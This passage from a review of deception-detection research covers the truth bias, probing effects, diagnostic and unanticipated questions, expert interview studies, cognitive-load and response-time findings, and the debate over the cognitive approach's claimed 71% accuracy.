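Participants resisted verdicts of "lie" more than verdicts of "true". They moved the score towards "true" by an average of 17 points on a 100-point scale when the accurate algorithm called a statement a lie, but towards "lie" by only 3 when it called a statement true. They also departed further from its verdicts of "lie" when it was more confident. This may be partly because someone who keeps to the middle of the scale will always be furthest from an extreme score. But across the two groups, disagreement grew with confidence only for verdicts of "lie", which suggests a real reluctance to accuse.

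Participants who believed they were better than the algorithm also tended to depart further from its judgments. Nothing was at stake, however, and people who have to answer for their decisions might behave differently. The outcome was worse in an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, which gave participants no information about the algorithm's accuracy or confidence. A real algorithm was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule its verdicts.

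### The presumption of honesty

Truth-default theory would predict a reluctance to accuse. In *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine (2014) traces failure to the presumption of honesty that people start with, before they consider any cues. They mostly don't ask themselves whether a speaker is lying. Levine considers this sensible, because most communication is honest and people could hardly communicate if they had to check every statement, but it means that liars occasionally deceive them. People become suspicious when something strong enough disturbs the presumption, such as a hidden motive, a contradiction or a warning from somebody else. Levine therefore puts more weight on what people say, and on the situation in which they say it, than on nonverbal behaviour.

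Weak cues explain why judges make many mistakes, but not why the mistakes favour the speaker. If people presume honesty, as the theory holds, they should misjudge lies more often than truths, and they do. Their accuracy should also fall as lies become more common, as it did when Levine, Park and colleagues varied the proportion of lies in their experiments.

Levine's theory also predicts that verdicts can change when the speaker's behaviour stays the same. Suppose two groups watch the same recording of a man describing a burglary, and one group learns he has recently doubled his insurance. Knowing about the motive should make that group more likely to suspect a lie. The cue explanation offers no reason for the groups to differ, since his face, voice and story are identical.

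Truth-default theory is less successful at explaining why accuracy is so low. Judges in an experiment expect some lies, which should weaken or remove their presumption of honesty, yet they still do little better than chance. The presumption can explain why people err toward believing the speaker, but weak cues are still needed to explain why suspicious judges do so badly.

The tendency to believe people also has another possible explanation. Levine and Street's *Lie–truth judgments* compares truth-default theory with the adaptive lie detector account, in which people reason in a roughly Bayesian way, combining what they already expect with whatever evidence they have. On this account, a judge who has only weak cues will fall back on the knowledge that most people are honest, and will usually answer "true" without presuming honesty by default. By the same reasoning, a judge who expected most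 speakers to lie should lean towards "lie". Levine and Street note that the two theories make many of the same predictions about behaviour, so the tendency to believe people does not settle which is correct.

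## Do judges who ask the questions do better than judges who watch?

Observers may do badly because they must rely on what the speaker chooses to tell them. A judge who can ask questions can follow up a vague answer or ask about something the liar has not prepared for. Police interviews are based on the idea that such questions help.

### Conversation partners and onlookers

Bond and DePaulo found 11 experiments that compared judges who talked with the speaker to judges who only watched. The judges who talked with the speaker were slightly better at telling truths from lies (effect size d = 0.286, versus 0.209 for those who watched), but the difference was not statistically significant.

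The partners were clearly more trusting, though. In the five experiments that recorded how often judges believed the sender, partners did so more often than onlookers (d = 0.26). Partners were also more trusting in comparisons between separate studies, where they called 65% of statements true and were right 52.3% of the time, while onlookers called 56% true and were right 54.1% of the time. If all these judges heard as many lies as truths, partners caught about 37% of the lies and onlookers about 49%. This is a rough estimate, because the figure for trust is based on only 13 groups of partners, and the gap in trust fell from about ten points to five when Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies. They think people are reluctant to conclude that someone they have just been talking to is a liar.

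The communication scholars David Buller and Judee Burgoon predicted this extra trust in 1996 in their interpersonal deception theory. They argued that lying in conversation differs from lying to a camera because both people adjust as they go. The liar has to invent a story, support it and suppress any behaviour that would discredit it, while the listener has to hide any suspicion. A liar who notices doubt changes his manner, and the listener may then realise that the liar has noticed. If the theory is right, a question can help the liar as well as the judge, since it may warn him that the judge doubts his story.

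Buller and Burgoon's theory has been hard to settle by experiment. In 2014 Levine, Park and three colleagues argued that the simple base-rate formula accounts for accuracy in conversation better than the theory does. Burgoon replied in *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model* that the formula describes accuracy but doesn't explain it, and that Levine and his colleagues had seriously mischaracterized her theory and the evidence for it. She has a point about the formula, which doesn't explain why a judge believes a conversation partner more readily than a stranger on a screen.

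Most of the conversation partners were not trained to question anyone, so police officers might gain more from the chance to ask questions. Researchers tested this with thirty officers. Some interrogated college students playing guilty or innocent suspects and could question them however they liked, while the others watched the interrogations on video. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but with only thirty officers, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for the questioners. The students were also acting, so the "guilty" ones had little reason to confess, and getting a confession is one of the main things that police questioning can do.

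### The probing effect

Researchers call follow-up questions probes. A probe either challenges the truth of what a speaker has said or asks for more information about it. Levine and McCornack (2001), in *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect*, reviewed the earlier experiments and found that probing did not make judges significantly more accurate. It made them more likely to believe the speaker, whether or not the speaker was lying, and this was true both of judges who asked the questions and of those who only watched. Levine and McCornack named this increase in belief the probing effect.

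The size of the effect varied widely. In a 1989 experiment by Buller and colleagues, judges who had probed their conversation partners rated them as more honest than judges who had not (r = .22, or a d of about 0.45). In a similar experiment two years later, the correlation was .57 (a d of about 1.4), which is very large for this field. James Stiff and Gerald Miller had earlier compared sceptical and supportive questions. Speakers who had faced sceptical questions came across as slightly more truthful (r = .14), even though viewers heard neutral questions dubbed over the originals.

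The usual explanation, based on Buller and Burgoon's thinking, was that a probe makes the sender realise the judge is suspicious, so he changes his behaviour to look honest and the judge believes him. Levine and McCornack pointed out that, of the nine changes earlier studies had found in the relevant behaviours, six should have made senders look less honest. For example, senders who were probed paused more and made more speech errors, which people tend to take as signs of lying.

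They then ran an experiment in which the sender's behaviour could not be the cause. They filmed 17 students explaining their answers to an attitude questionnaire. An assistant had changed two of each student's four answers by half the length of the scale, and the students had to defend the altered answers as their own. After each explanation, the interviewer asked them to say a little more. The researchers chose eight of these interviews, four with lies and four with truths, and made four versions of the tape. One kept the neutral follow-up question, one replaced it with a supportive question, one replaced it with a hostile question beginning "I don't think you really circled that", and one had no follow-up question. The senders' words and gestures were identical in every version.

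Each of 337 people watched one version, and those who heard a follow-up question rated the senders as more honest. The result also went against a second explanation, that probing makes judges more confident and therefore more trusting. Levine and McCornack suggested instead that people use a rule of thumb and trust someone more simply because he has been questioned. Their next experiment, with 136 people, gave ambiguous results, and a third, with 143, fitted the idea. The probing effect is therefore better established than any explanation of it.

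These experiments are a weak test of questioning in general. A student who is asked to say more about an opinion she doesn't hold can easily think of reasons for it, and the judge can't check whether they are hers. Liars and truth tellers have the same easy task, so their answers are unlikely to differ much. In his review of the field, *Active Deception Detection* (2014), Levine concluded that merely talking to a speaker or asking questions produces much the same results as passive watching. He thought that questioning helps when it yields something to check against the facts, prompts liars and truth tellers to respond differently, or persuades liars to admit the truth.

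### Diagnostic questions

Liars and truth tellers tend to answer a diagnostic question differently. Suppose a hundred people have played a quiz for money, and fifty of them cheated with a partner's help. An interviewer asks each of them, "Did you cheat?" If they all say no, she has learned nothing. She then says she will talk to the partner next and asks what the partner will tell her. Forty of the fifty honest players say the partner will confirm that nobody cheated, and ten hedge. Thirty-five of the cheats hedge, because they don't know whether the partner will keep quiet. A judge who treats hedging as a sign of lying will be right about 35 cheats and 40 honest players, or 75% of the players.

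A question can also mislead the judge. Suppose the interviewer had begun by saying, "I know you cheated." This flusters 30 of the 50 honest players but only 15 of the 50 cheats, who were half expecting the accusation. A judge who treats being flustered as a sign of lying will be right about 15 cheats and 20 honest players, or 35% of the players. His rule is much the same as before, that uneasy people are lying, but his accuracy is 40 points lower because the interviewer began differently.

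The proportion of liars also matters. If only ten of the hundred players had cheated, and cheats and honest players had each hedged about the partner at the same rates as before, 28% of those who hedged would have been cheats.

*Diagnostic Utility* (Levine, Blair and Clare, 2014) reports six experiments with questions designed to raise or lower judges' accuracy. In the first three, useful questions brought accuracy above 70% for both students and experienced judges. In the fourth and fifth, federal investigators did worse than chance with questions designed to mislead, while students did not. The sixth compared three sets of questions, each heard by experienced and inexperienced judges, and accuracy ranged from 32% to 73% depending on the set.

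A judge who scored 32% on an even mix of truths and lies, where guessing would score about 50%, could have scored 68% by reversing every verdict. The answers must therefore have contained information that the judges interpreted the wrong way round. Hartwig and Bond did not find this pattern when they pooled ordinary cues, but a badly chosen question seems able to cause it. In Medical Xpress' *Experts close to perfect in determining truth in interrogations* (2014), Levine said that bad questions "can make honest people appear guilty".

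It isn't clear why the investigators were more easily misled than the students. They may have had firmer ideas about how a guilty person answers and applied them to honest people who were unsettled by the questions. Earlier research on police gives this some support. According to Palo Alto University's *Interview Style and Deception Detection*, Christian Meissner and Saul Kassin reviewed six studies, did one of their own, and found that investigators with training and experience were no more accurate than others but were more inclined to think people were lying.

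The choice of questions does not always make so much difference. Levine, Shulman and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Accusatory, Non-Accusatory, Bait, and False Evidence Questioning*, gave 104 people a chance to cheat for a cash prize and then interviewed them in one of four ways. Some interviewers accused the person, some asked questions without accusing, some hinted that incriminating evidence might turn up (bait questions), and some claimed to have evidence that did not exist. When 157 other people watched the recordings, their accuracy was about the same for all four kinds of interview. These interviews may have differed mainly in how hard they pressed the suspect, whereas the six experiments of 2014 used questions chosen for the answers they would draw out.

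Only one study has tried to repeat the 2014 results in another country. In *Deception detection and question effects*, Levine (2023) had 81 South Korean students judge interviews with Americans, conducted in English. Their accuracy was around 30% with the worst questions and up to 65% with the best. The top figure was lower than in the American experiments, perhaps because people listening in a second language rely more on how a speaker looks and sounds than on the details of what he says. The replication extends the finding to a different group of judges, but it isn't independent, because Levine ran it himself, and it doesn't test whether the questions would work as well on other liars, because the interviewees were still Americans.

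### The expert interviews

*Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) reports the highest accuracy in this literature. The speakers were students who played the same kind of cheating game as the people in Levine's videos, with an unguarded answer sheet and a partner secretly working for the researchers. This time the game was a difficult quiz with cash prizes for correct answers, and the partner encouraged the student to cheat. In the first experiment, four of the 33 students cheated.

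An expert interrogator then interviewed every student for about four minutes. He trained police and military personnel and was qualified in the Reid technique, an American interrogation method that aims to get a confession. *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) describes his questions. He asked the students how they had known the answers they got right, which is easier to explain for someone who knew them than for someone who read them off a sheet. He asked how a person might go about cheating. He told them he would interview their partner next and asked what the partner would say. Finally, he threatened an investigation if the student had cheated to sabotage the study, but suggested that cheating for the money wouldn't be so bad. All four cheats confessed, none of the honest students did, and the expert judged all 33 students correctly.

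The researchers repeated the experiment with five other experts, all American federal agents with experience in interrogation and polygraph testing. Each agent questioned students in his or her own way, for three to about 17 minutes. In 40 of the 89 interviews, either the student or the partner had cheated. In 87 interviews (97.8%), the agents judged correctly whether anyone had cheated. They also had to say who had done it, and were right 95.5% of the time. Three of the five made no mistakes about whether anyone had cheated, and the lowest score was 94.7%.

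Other students then watched the recordings. In the first experiment, 136 students were right 79.1% of the time on average, according to the researchers' abstract, although Jarrett gives 92.7%. In the second, 34 students judged a random sample of 36 interviews and were right 93.6% of the time. They had no special training, yet came within about four points of the agents. In this setting, much of the advantage therefore seems to come from the questions and the answers they produce, which people watching can hear too.

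### How much do the expert results rest on confessions?

When a cheat confesses, the judge has no lie to detect. We can calculate from the published figures how well a judge would have done by simply accepting every confession and believing every denial.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 33 | 89 |
| Interviews in which someone had cheated | 4 | 40 |
| Of these, interviews with a confession | 4 | 34 |
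| Right if the judge says that nobody cheated | 29 (87.9%) | 49 (55.1%) |
| Right if the judge accepts confessions and believes denials | 33 (100%) | 83 (93.3%) |
| Experts' correct verdicts | 33 (100%) | 87 (97.8%) |

In the first experiment the simple judge does exactly as well as the expert. The expert's 100% is a remarkable result for getting confessions, but it is not evidence that he could tell a liar's denial from an honest one, since no liar was still denying it by the end. The students who watched the second set of recordings may also have needed little skill. If the random sample included the confessions and had about the same mixture as the whole set, they could have scored about 93% by following the simple rule, almost exactly their actual score.

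The second experiment contains some evidence of skill beyond this. In 55 interviews nobody confessed, and in six of those somebody had cheated. The agents made only two mistakes in all, so they must have caught at least four of the six. Someone who picked six of the 55 interviews at random would have less than one chance in a thousand of finding four of the cheating cases. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the evidence that the agents can detect a lie when the speaker sticks to it still comes from only six interviews.

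Observers in the 2013 experiment were right 72% of the time overall and 70% when the researchers left out the confessions. A further adjustment for the share of people who had cheated lowered accuracy to 62%, which is better than the usual 54% but far below the figures for the expert interviews. Confessions depended heavily on the interviewer's tactics, with 80% of the people faced with false evidence confessing, compared with 20% of those questioned without accusation.

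Getting a confession is a legitimate way for an interviewer to detect a lie. A detective wants to know what happened, and four minutes of questioning that gets a liar to confess is more useful to her than a correct guess. According to Medical Xpress, earlier studies in which experts could question suspects either made the experts follow the researchers' script or did not let them seek a confession. This may partly explain why those studies found accuracy only just above 50%.

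Suspects outside the laboratory might not confess so readily. The students had cheated at a quiz a few minutes earlier, at somebody else's suggestion, and the first interviewer had told them that cheating for money was not so serious. A person facing prison has much more to lose by confessing. The two experiments also don't establish that the method is safe. They produced no false confessions in the 78 interviews where nobody had cheated, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate of almost 4%.

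Knowing the situation also helped the experts. They knew what the temptation was and who else had been in the room, and they could ask about a quiz so hard that a run of correct answers was suspicious. An interviewer who knows nothing about the events has far less to ask about. Levine and colleagues concluded that high accuracy may require a setting where the content of the answers is useful and encouraging people to be honest might work.

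Only six experts conducted the interviews, and the researchers did not compare them with untrained people asking their own questions. The experiments therefore can't show whether untrained people with a good list of questions would have done as well.

### A test in another laboratory

The closest independent test is *Police officers' ability to detect lies within a deception paradigm* (2017), by Taeko Wachi and colleagues, most of them at Japan's National Research Institute of Police Science. They recruited 234 men aged 20 to 50, about a fifth of them students, and had them solve problems individually. A man working for the researchers then asked each participant for his answer to the last problem. Anyone who told him had broken the rules and counted as guilty. Eleven police officers, who had worked as detectives for ten years on average, interviewed the participants and classified more than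 90% of them correctly.

This experiment depends less on confessions, because 160 of the men did not admit to cheating. The officers were right about 140 of them, or 87.5%. If only 20 of the 160 were guilty, though, an officer who believed every denial would have scored the same. Still, the result comes from a different research group, with older participants and working police officers. It is also far above the 56% that Palo Alto University gives as the average for police in 28 earlier studies, in which most officers only watched.

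Wachi and colleagues attributed the officers' success partly to their knowledge of the facts and partly to hearing each man's account before asking about those facts. The officers used one of three interview styles: building a relationship with the participant, presenting two pieces of evidence one at a time after his account, or using no special technique. The style made no significant difference to how well they told guilty deniers from innocent ones. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a well-informed interviewer can do much better than 54%, but not the claim that one way of questioning is better than another. Presenting the evidence may even have been a disadvantage, since officers who did so were more likely to believe guilty men who kept denying their guilt.

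## Is lying harder work than telling the truth?

The Japanese officers knew some of the facts beforehand. An interviewer without such knowledge could still have an advantage if lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, because a liar under strain may hesitate, contradict himself or run out of things to say. Several interview techniques try to increase this strain, and the idea of supervising AI systems through debate similarly assumes that false answers are harder to defend than true ones. Psychologists can test whether lying is harder without asking anyone to detect a lie.

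### What a liar has to do

Suppose a man burgles a shop on Tuesday evening and tells a detective he was at the cinema. He has to invent an evening, including which film he saw and how he got there. His story has to fit what the detective knows or could find out, such as when the film was showing. He has to remember what he has said in case she asks again, and keep the burglary out of his answers while it is on his mind. He also has to watch her for signs of doubt while trying to look relaxed. A man who really went to the cinema mostly just has to remember his evening.

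Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, in *Lying Takes Time* (2017), suggest that the effort comes from much the same tasks: keeping the truth and the lie in mind together, suppressing the true answer, and switching between honesty and deceit. People say that lying takes more effort than telling the truth. Brain scans also show more activity during lies in frontal regions that are active in other demanding tasks, and researchers have found no region that is consistently more active during truths.

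Some lies take much less of this work than others. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* (Walczyk, Igou and colleagues, 2013) describes a model in which hearing a question usually brings the true answer to mind automatically. The speaker then decides whether to lie, suppresses the truth, makes up something plausible and says it. Each step can take effort, but someone who settled on his story the day before only has to remember it.

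### Timing truths and lies

If lying involves extra mental steps, it should take longer than telling the truth. Researchers test this by having people answer simple questions on a computer as fast as they can, some truthfully and others with a lie. In the Sheffield Lie Test, for example, the colour of each question indicates whether to lie. The researchers then compare each person's average time over at least 20 lies with their average over at least 20 truths.

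Suchotzki and colleagues pooled 114 such experiments, with 3,307 participants. Lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truths on average. The gap was 180 milliseconds in the Sheffield Lie Test but only 49 in the Concealed Information Test, in which people deny recognising a detail, such as their own first name, that appears among irrelevant ones. The overall effect size was d = 1.26, or 1.05 after a correction for unpublished studies. Truths were not significantly slower than lies in any of the 114 experiments, but the researchers had excluded one outlier with a huge effect in the opposite direction. Participants in that experiment rarely answered "yes", and did so only when telling the truth, so the rarity of that answer could have slowed them down.

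The d above 1 for response times can't be compared directly with the 0.10 of a typical behavioural cue, because the two figures are on different scales. Suchotzki and colleagues compared each person's lies with the same person's truths and divided the average gap by how much that gap varied between people. The gap varies little, because someone who is slow at telling the truth is usually slow at lying too. Where studies did not report the correlation between the two times, the researchers mostly assumed it was .88. With that correlation, a d of 1.05 becomes roughly 0.5 on the scale used for behavioural cues. Someone who knew only a stranger's average response time, and not how fast that person normally answers, would then tell lies from truths correctly about 60% of the time.

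In ordinary interviews, the delay almost disappears. Two older meta-analyses of interview studies found effects of d = 0.02 and d = 0.13, neither significant. A third, by Sporer and Schwandt, found a small but reliable delay of d = 0.177, according to *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech*. Suchotzki and colleagues point out that interview researchers often used stopwatches, asked few questions and did not press people to answer quickly, which could well have hidden a real effect. But detectives work under the same conditions, so they are unlikely to notice the delay either.

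People can also hide the delay deliberately. In 17 further experiments, researchers told participants how the test worked or how to beat it, for instance by slowing down their truthful answers. The gap between lies and truths fell to d = 0.13, which was indistinguishable from zero. About half of these experiments used a test that presents truths and lies in separate blocks, so participants could apply one strategy to a whole block. Other tests may be harder to beat. Slowing down on truths hides the effort of lying without reducing it, but practice may reduce it. *Deception research today* describes an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which participants were briefly trained to lie faster, after which their response times for lies and truths were indistinguishable.

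These tests measure only part of what the burglar has to do. Participants press a key when told to lie, without inventing a story or facing a listener who may ask for more. The experiments are good evidence that people need extra time to override a true answer already in their minds. They don't show how hard it is to make up an evening at the cinema. That could be much harder, or it could be easier if the liar has had a week to think about it.

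### Adding a second task

If lying already takes up much of a person's attention, a second task should disrupt lies more than truths. Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues (2018), in *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?*, tested this prediction by pooling 21 timing experiments with 792 participants. In most of them, participants had a second task while answering, such as remembering a string of letters. In others, participants were questioned in a foreign language, kept short of sleep or given a deadline for answers.

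| | Truths | Lies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra burden | 1,019 ms | 1,205 ms | 186 ms |
| With the extra burden | 1,054 ms | 1,201 ms | 147 ms |

The burden slowed truthful answers but left lies about as fast as before, so the two became harder to tell apart. The gap in speed narrowed significantly in eight experiments, widened significantly in two, and showed no reliable change in the other 11. The average effect was small (g = −0.18, where g is a version of d adjusted for small samples). It was close to zero in published experiments (−0.02) and larger in unpublished ones (−0.34).

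Verschuere and colleagues compare the truth to a fast car and the lie to a slow one. The fast car arrives first on an open road, but in a traffic jam both are equally slow. The researchers admit that this comparison is speculative. It only partly fits their averages, because a traffic jam should delay the slow car too, and the lies did not slow down. Perhaps participants already took long enough over a lie to absorb the extra work, while their true answers were too quick to absorb it.

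A moderate load could increase the difference, while too much could erase it. Sánchez, Masip and Gómez-Ariza (2020), in *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, therefore increased the load step by step. Students read general-knowledge statements aloud and answered whether each was true. A letter on the screen indicated whether to answer honestly or lie. They also had to remember the last word of every statement, in sets that grew from two statements to five. The experiment included weak electrical stimulation of the brain, but the researchers tested the effect of load in a group that received only a sham version. The main analysis included 16 members of that group.

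With two words to remember, these students followed the instruction every time they were told to be truthful but only 81% of the time when told to lie (d = 1.47). With five words, the figures were 95% and 91%, and the gap was no longer significant (d = 0.47). Compliance rose by ten points for lies and fell by only five for truths, although the researchers emphasised that the load had made truth-telling worse. Every student did the sets in order of size, so practice at lying may have offset some of the effect of load. With so few students, neither explanation is secure. Lies were slower than truths by a similar amount at every level of load.

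A second task may still expose a liar through mistakes in the task itself. Sánchez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people sorted objects by touch while an interviewer questioned them. Liars sorted more objects wrongly per minute than truth tellers. Because the participants had to give an account of themselves rather than press a key, the result suggests that lying in an interview does use up attention, though liars' answers may not sound any different.

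### When lying is not harder

Rehearsal should make lying take less effort. In the version of their model that Walczyk and colleagues adapted to prepared lies, the liar remembers to lie instead of deciding to, and recalls an answer and adjusts it to the situation instead of making one up. Consistent with this, Bond and DePaulo found that judges had more difficulty detecting prepared lies than unprepared ones (d = −0.144). The difference is small, however, and it does not prove that preparation reduced the effort, because prepared lies may be harder to detect simply because they are better stories.

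Timing experiments have given mixed results on whether preparation or frequent lying narrows the gap between lies and truths. *Reaction Time of Motor Responses in Two-Stimulus Paradigms Involving Deception and Congruity* (Vendemia, Buzan and Simon-Dack, 2005) reports three studies in which lies were slower than truths by a constant amount, however prepared people were to deceive. In other experiments, frequent lying has reduced the gap. In *When deception becomes easy*, truths took 1,410 milliseconds and lies 1,577, but on one of the two types of trial the gap was about the same whether people lied often or seldom. Being ready to press the wrong key is also quite different from having rehearsed an alibi, so these results don't show how much rehearsal helps someone who has to tell a story.

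A liar can also adapt a true story. If the burglar went to the cinema on Monday, he can describe that visit as if it happened on Tuesday. He remembers the queue, the film and the walk home, and needs to be careful only about the day. Walczyk and colleagues say that people alter real memories slightly where they can, because this makes a lie more plausible and less work. Looking for a lack of detail would not help catch this liar, since most of his details are genuine. The detective would do better to ask about something that happened only on Tuesday, such as a power cut in the middle of the film.

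Lies of omission need no story. A man who tells his wife about a business trip but leaves out an affair has nothing to invent and little to keep consistent. He does have to avoid mentioning the affair, which may be harder than it seems. The psychologists Lane and Wegner proposed that trying not to think about a secret makes it come to mind more often, and they found support for this in four studies. He still has less to do than the burglar until his wife asks whom he had dinner with on Thursday, when he must admit the affair, refuse to answer or make something up.

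Everyday lies may take less effort than the truth. A guest who tells his host he enjoyed a dull dinner is giving the conventional answer, and he would have to think much harder to say politely that he didn't. The timing experiments have little bearing on such lies, because the experimenter decided when each participant would lie. Other researchers have given people a chance to win money by lying and found that they lied more often when they were tired or had little time, as if lying were their first impulse. *Limited capacity to lie* (2014), by contrast, reports that mental load interferes with dishonesty. Suchotzki and colleagues suggest that temptation may make it easier to decide to lie without making the lie easier to carry out.

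Some truths are hard to tell. A woman asked where she was on a Tuesday evening three months ago has to search her memory and work out what she usually did at that time, whereas someone with something to hide can say "at home". An honest man who spent the evening with a lover must decide how much to reveal, choose his words and watch how the detective reacts, as a liar does. Emotion alone can slow an answer. In *Can You Catch a Liar?*, people took 16 milliseconds longer to answer emotional questions than neutral ones, and 26 milliseconds longer to lie than to tell the truth. Lying did not slow people significantly when the question concerned something false. The communication researcher Steven McCornack and his colleagues argued in 2014 that telling the truth can sometimes be harder than lying. In none of the experiments Suchotzki and colleagues pooled was telling the truth harder, but those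 experiments mostly asked for truths that are easy to tell.

### Telling the story again

A second interview may be harder for a liar than the first, because he has to remember what he invented. Granhag and Strömwall interviewed people several times and found that liars contradicted themselves no more often than truth tellers. Their explanation was that liars try hard to repeat the same account, while truth tellers reconstruct the event from memory, which changes a little with every attempt. A detective who treats small discrepancies as evidence of guilt will therefore often suspect the wrong person.

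Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, thought that those experiments had made repetition too easy, because the questions were predictable and the participants knew they would be interviewed again. In their own experiment, 24 students stole a wallet and 24 others spent the time on harmless tasks in an office, such as playing Tetris and watching part of a documentary. The thieves had to claim that they had been doing the tasks. They could first ask the experimenter anything about the tasks, but only five of their 215 questions concerned incidental details, such as what was on the walls.

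An interviewer then asked 16 specific questions about the alibi, half of them about incidental details, and pressed for quick answers. A week later, without warning, another interviewer asked the same questions. Truth tellers gave the same answer both times to 89% of the questions and liars to 71%. A statistical formula based on this consistency classified 69% of the students correctly. Surprisingly, liars and truth tellers differed more on the main events than on the incidental details. Liars evaded more questions about incidental details, and answering "I don't know" in both interviews would count as consistent.

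The interviewers were right only 54% of the time. They couldn't use the inconsistencies because nobody conducted both of a student's interviews. Someone who compared the two recordings could have used the contradictions, but hearing a liar struggle through one interview was apparently not enough to identify the lie.

Liars in this experiment also rated the interviews as more demanding than truth tellers did (d of about 1 on both occasions), as the theory of mental burden predicts. But the experiment had no unhurried group, so it cannot show whether pressing for quick answers made the liars less consistent. Liars also knew much less about the office, answering 33% of the questions correctly, compared with 84% for truth tellers. More time to think would not help a student describe something he never saw, such as the poster of Homer Simpson on the wall.

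Lying is not always harder than telling the truth. The claim that unprepared lies are harder is better supported, but it depends on what the liar has to do. The evidence is strongest when a question asks for something that a truth teller can easily remember and a liar has not prepared. Adding mental strain without asking such a question may only slow down honest people.

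## Do interviews designed to burden liars improve detection?

Some psychologists, notably Aldert Vrij, think interviewers should make interviews harder for liars rather than wait for them to give themselves away. This method, the cognitive approach, aims to widen the difference between liars and truth tellers. It relies largely on the idea that lying takes more effort than telling the truth, which is true of some lies but not others.

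### The three techniques

Suppose the detective is again questioning the burglar who claims that he spent Tuesday evening at the cinema. To add mental load, she might ask him to describe the evening in reverse order, starting with when he got home. He then has to remember an invented story while reversing it, and the extra work should make him hesitate or slip. A man who really went to the cinema also has to make an effort, but he can work backwards through his memory. Interviewers can also add load by giving the person a second task or questioning him in a foreign language.

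She might instead ask something he hasn't prepared for, such as "Where was the ticket desk in relation to the entrance?" Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018) explain in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* that liars guess what an interviewer will ask and prepare a script, so an unexpected question forces them to improvise, while truth tellers can still consult the same memory. In a 2009 experiment by Vrij and colleagues, pairs of people described having lunch together in a restaurant, and some pairs were lying. The lying pairs contradicted each other more than the honest pairs did when the interviewer asked where they had sat in relation to the front door or how long the food had taken to arrive, but not when he asked in general terms what they had done there.

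The last technique is to encourage the person to say more, with a prompt such as "Tell me everything that happened in the queue, even if it seems unimportant." Liars prefer to keep a story short because each new detail is one more thing to remember and could lead to a contradiction. Some interviewers first play a model statement, a very detailed account of an unrelated event, to show how much detail they expect. Truth tellers should then have plenty to add.

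Not all of these techniques depend on effort. An unexpected question may expose the burglar simply because he has never seen the ticket desk.

### The dispute over the 71% figure

*A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) pooled the studies of these techniques, 14 of which directly compared a cognitive interview with a standard one. Total accuracy was 71% with the cognitive approach and 56% with the standard approach. The improvement was larger for lies (67% against 47%) than for truths (67% against 57%).

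These figures cannot all describe the same judgements. Total accuracy always lies between the accuracy on truths and the accuracy on lies, so a method that correctly judges about 67% of each must be right about 67% overall, not 71%. The mismatch suggests that the pool contained different kinds of results, presumably because some studies reported only a total. The gain is about 15 percentage points whichever figures one uses.

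Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach to lie detection*, reanalysed the data and objected that Vrij and colleagues had combined people's verdicts with the classifications of statistical formulas. When Levine and colleagues separated the two, the formulas were right 78% of the time and the people 62%, according to Parkhouse and Ormerod. A pool with seven human results for every nine from formulas would average 71%. A police force that adopted the method because of that average would expect its officers to be more accurate than the people in the studies were.

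Levine and colleagues also argued that accuracy in the standard interviews used as controls was unusually low, which made the cognitive interviews look better by comparison. Total accuracy of 56% is ordinary for human judges but low for a pool that includes formulas, which Hartwig and Bond found to be right nearly 70% of the time without any special interview. The same problem can affect single experiments. In one by Vrij and colleagues, police officers caught 60% of the lies when suspects told their stories in reverse order and 42% when they used the normal order. That is a gain of 18 points, but it would be only 12 if compared with the roughly 48% of lies that people catch in ordinary experiments.

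This objection holds only in some cases. If a control group did badly because the liars in that experiment were unusually good, the cognitive interview faced equally good liars, and the 18 points are a fair estimate of its benefit. A low control score is misleading if it arose by luck, or if journals were more likely to publish experiments in which the control group happened to do badly.

Levine and colleagues' remaining objection was that the results most favourable to the cognitive approach came from the least reliable data. Results can be unreliable when an experiment collects few judgements. If a technique is useless and twenty judges each make one decision, about one experiment in eight will still show an accuracy of 65% or more by chance. With two hundred decisions, this would almost never happen. When high accuracy figures come mainly from unreliable experiments, they are likely to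 shrink in better ones.

Vrij and his co-authors replied that the reanalysis supported their main results. Levine and colleagues did still find an advantage for the cognitive approach, though a much smaller one than the original article claimed. But the critics are right that 71% is not an estimate of how well a person can detect lies. Treating it as one is a mistake that matters because a detective has to reach a verdict without a formula.

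The formulas' 78% still suggests that the interviews draw out differences somebody could use, even if the average observer does not. The formulas would probably do somewhat worse on new statements, though.

### Naive and informed observers

Mac Giolla and Luke's (2021) meta-analysis, *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?*, avoided the problem of mixed results by examining only human judgements. It covered 23 studies with nearly 3,000 participants, according to ZME Science's *How to spot a liar*. Mac Giolla and Luke separated naive observers from informed observers, who had been told which cues to look for.

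| Observers of cognitive interviews | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60.0% | 56.4% to 63.5% |
| All, after correction for publication bias | 55.0% | 48.8% to 61.2% |
| Naive | 52.4% | 48.8% to 55.9% |
| Informed | 75.8% | 71.5% to 79.9% |

After the correction for publication bias, the confidence interval (the range of true averages that fit the data reasonably well) includes 50%, so the overall result is compatible with no ability at all. But the average of 60% describes neither group of observers, because it combines people who are right 76% of the time, with roughly a third of the weight, and people who are right 52% of the time.

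The figure for naive observers means that the interview alone does not help the person watching it. Someone who watches a suspect tell his story backwards, without being told what to look for, will detect lies about as well as by tossing a coin. This applies to a juror watching a recorded police interview, and to a detective who has learned to ask the questions but not to interpret the answers.

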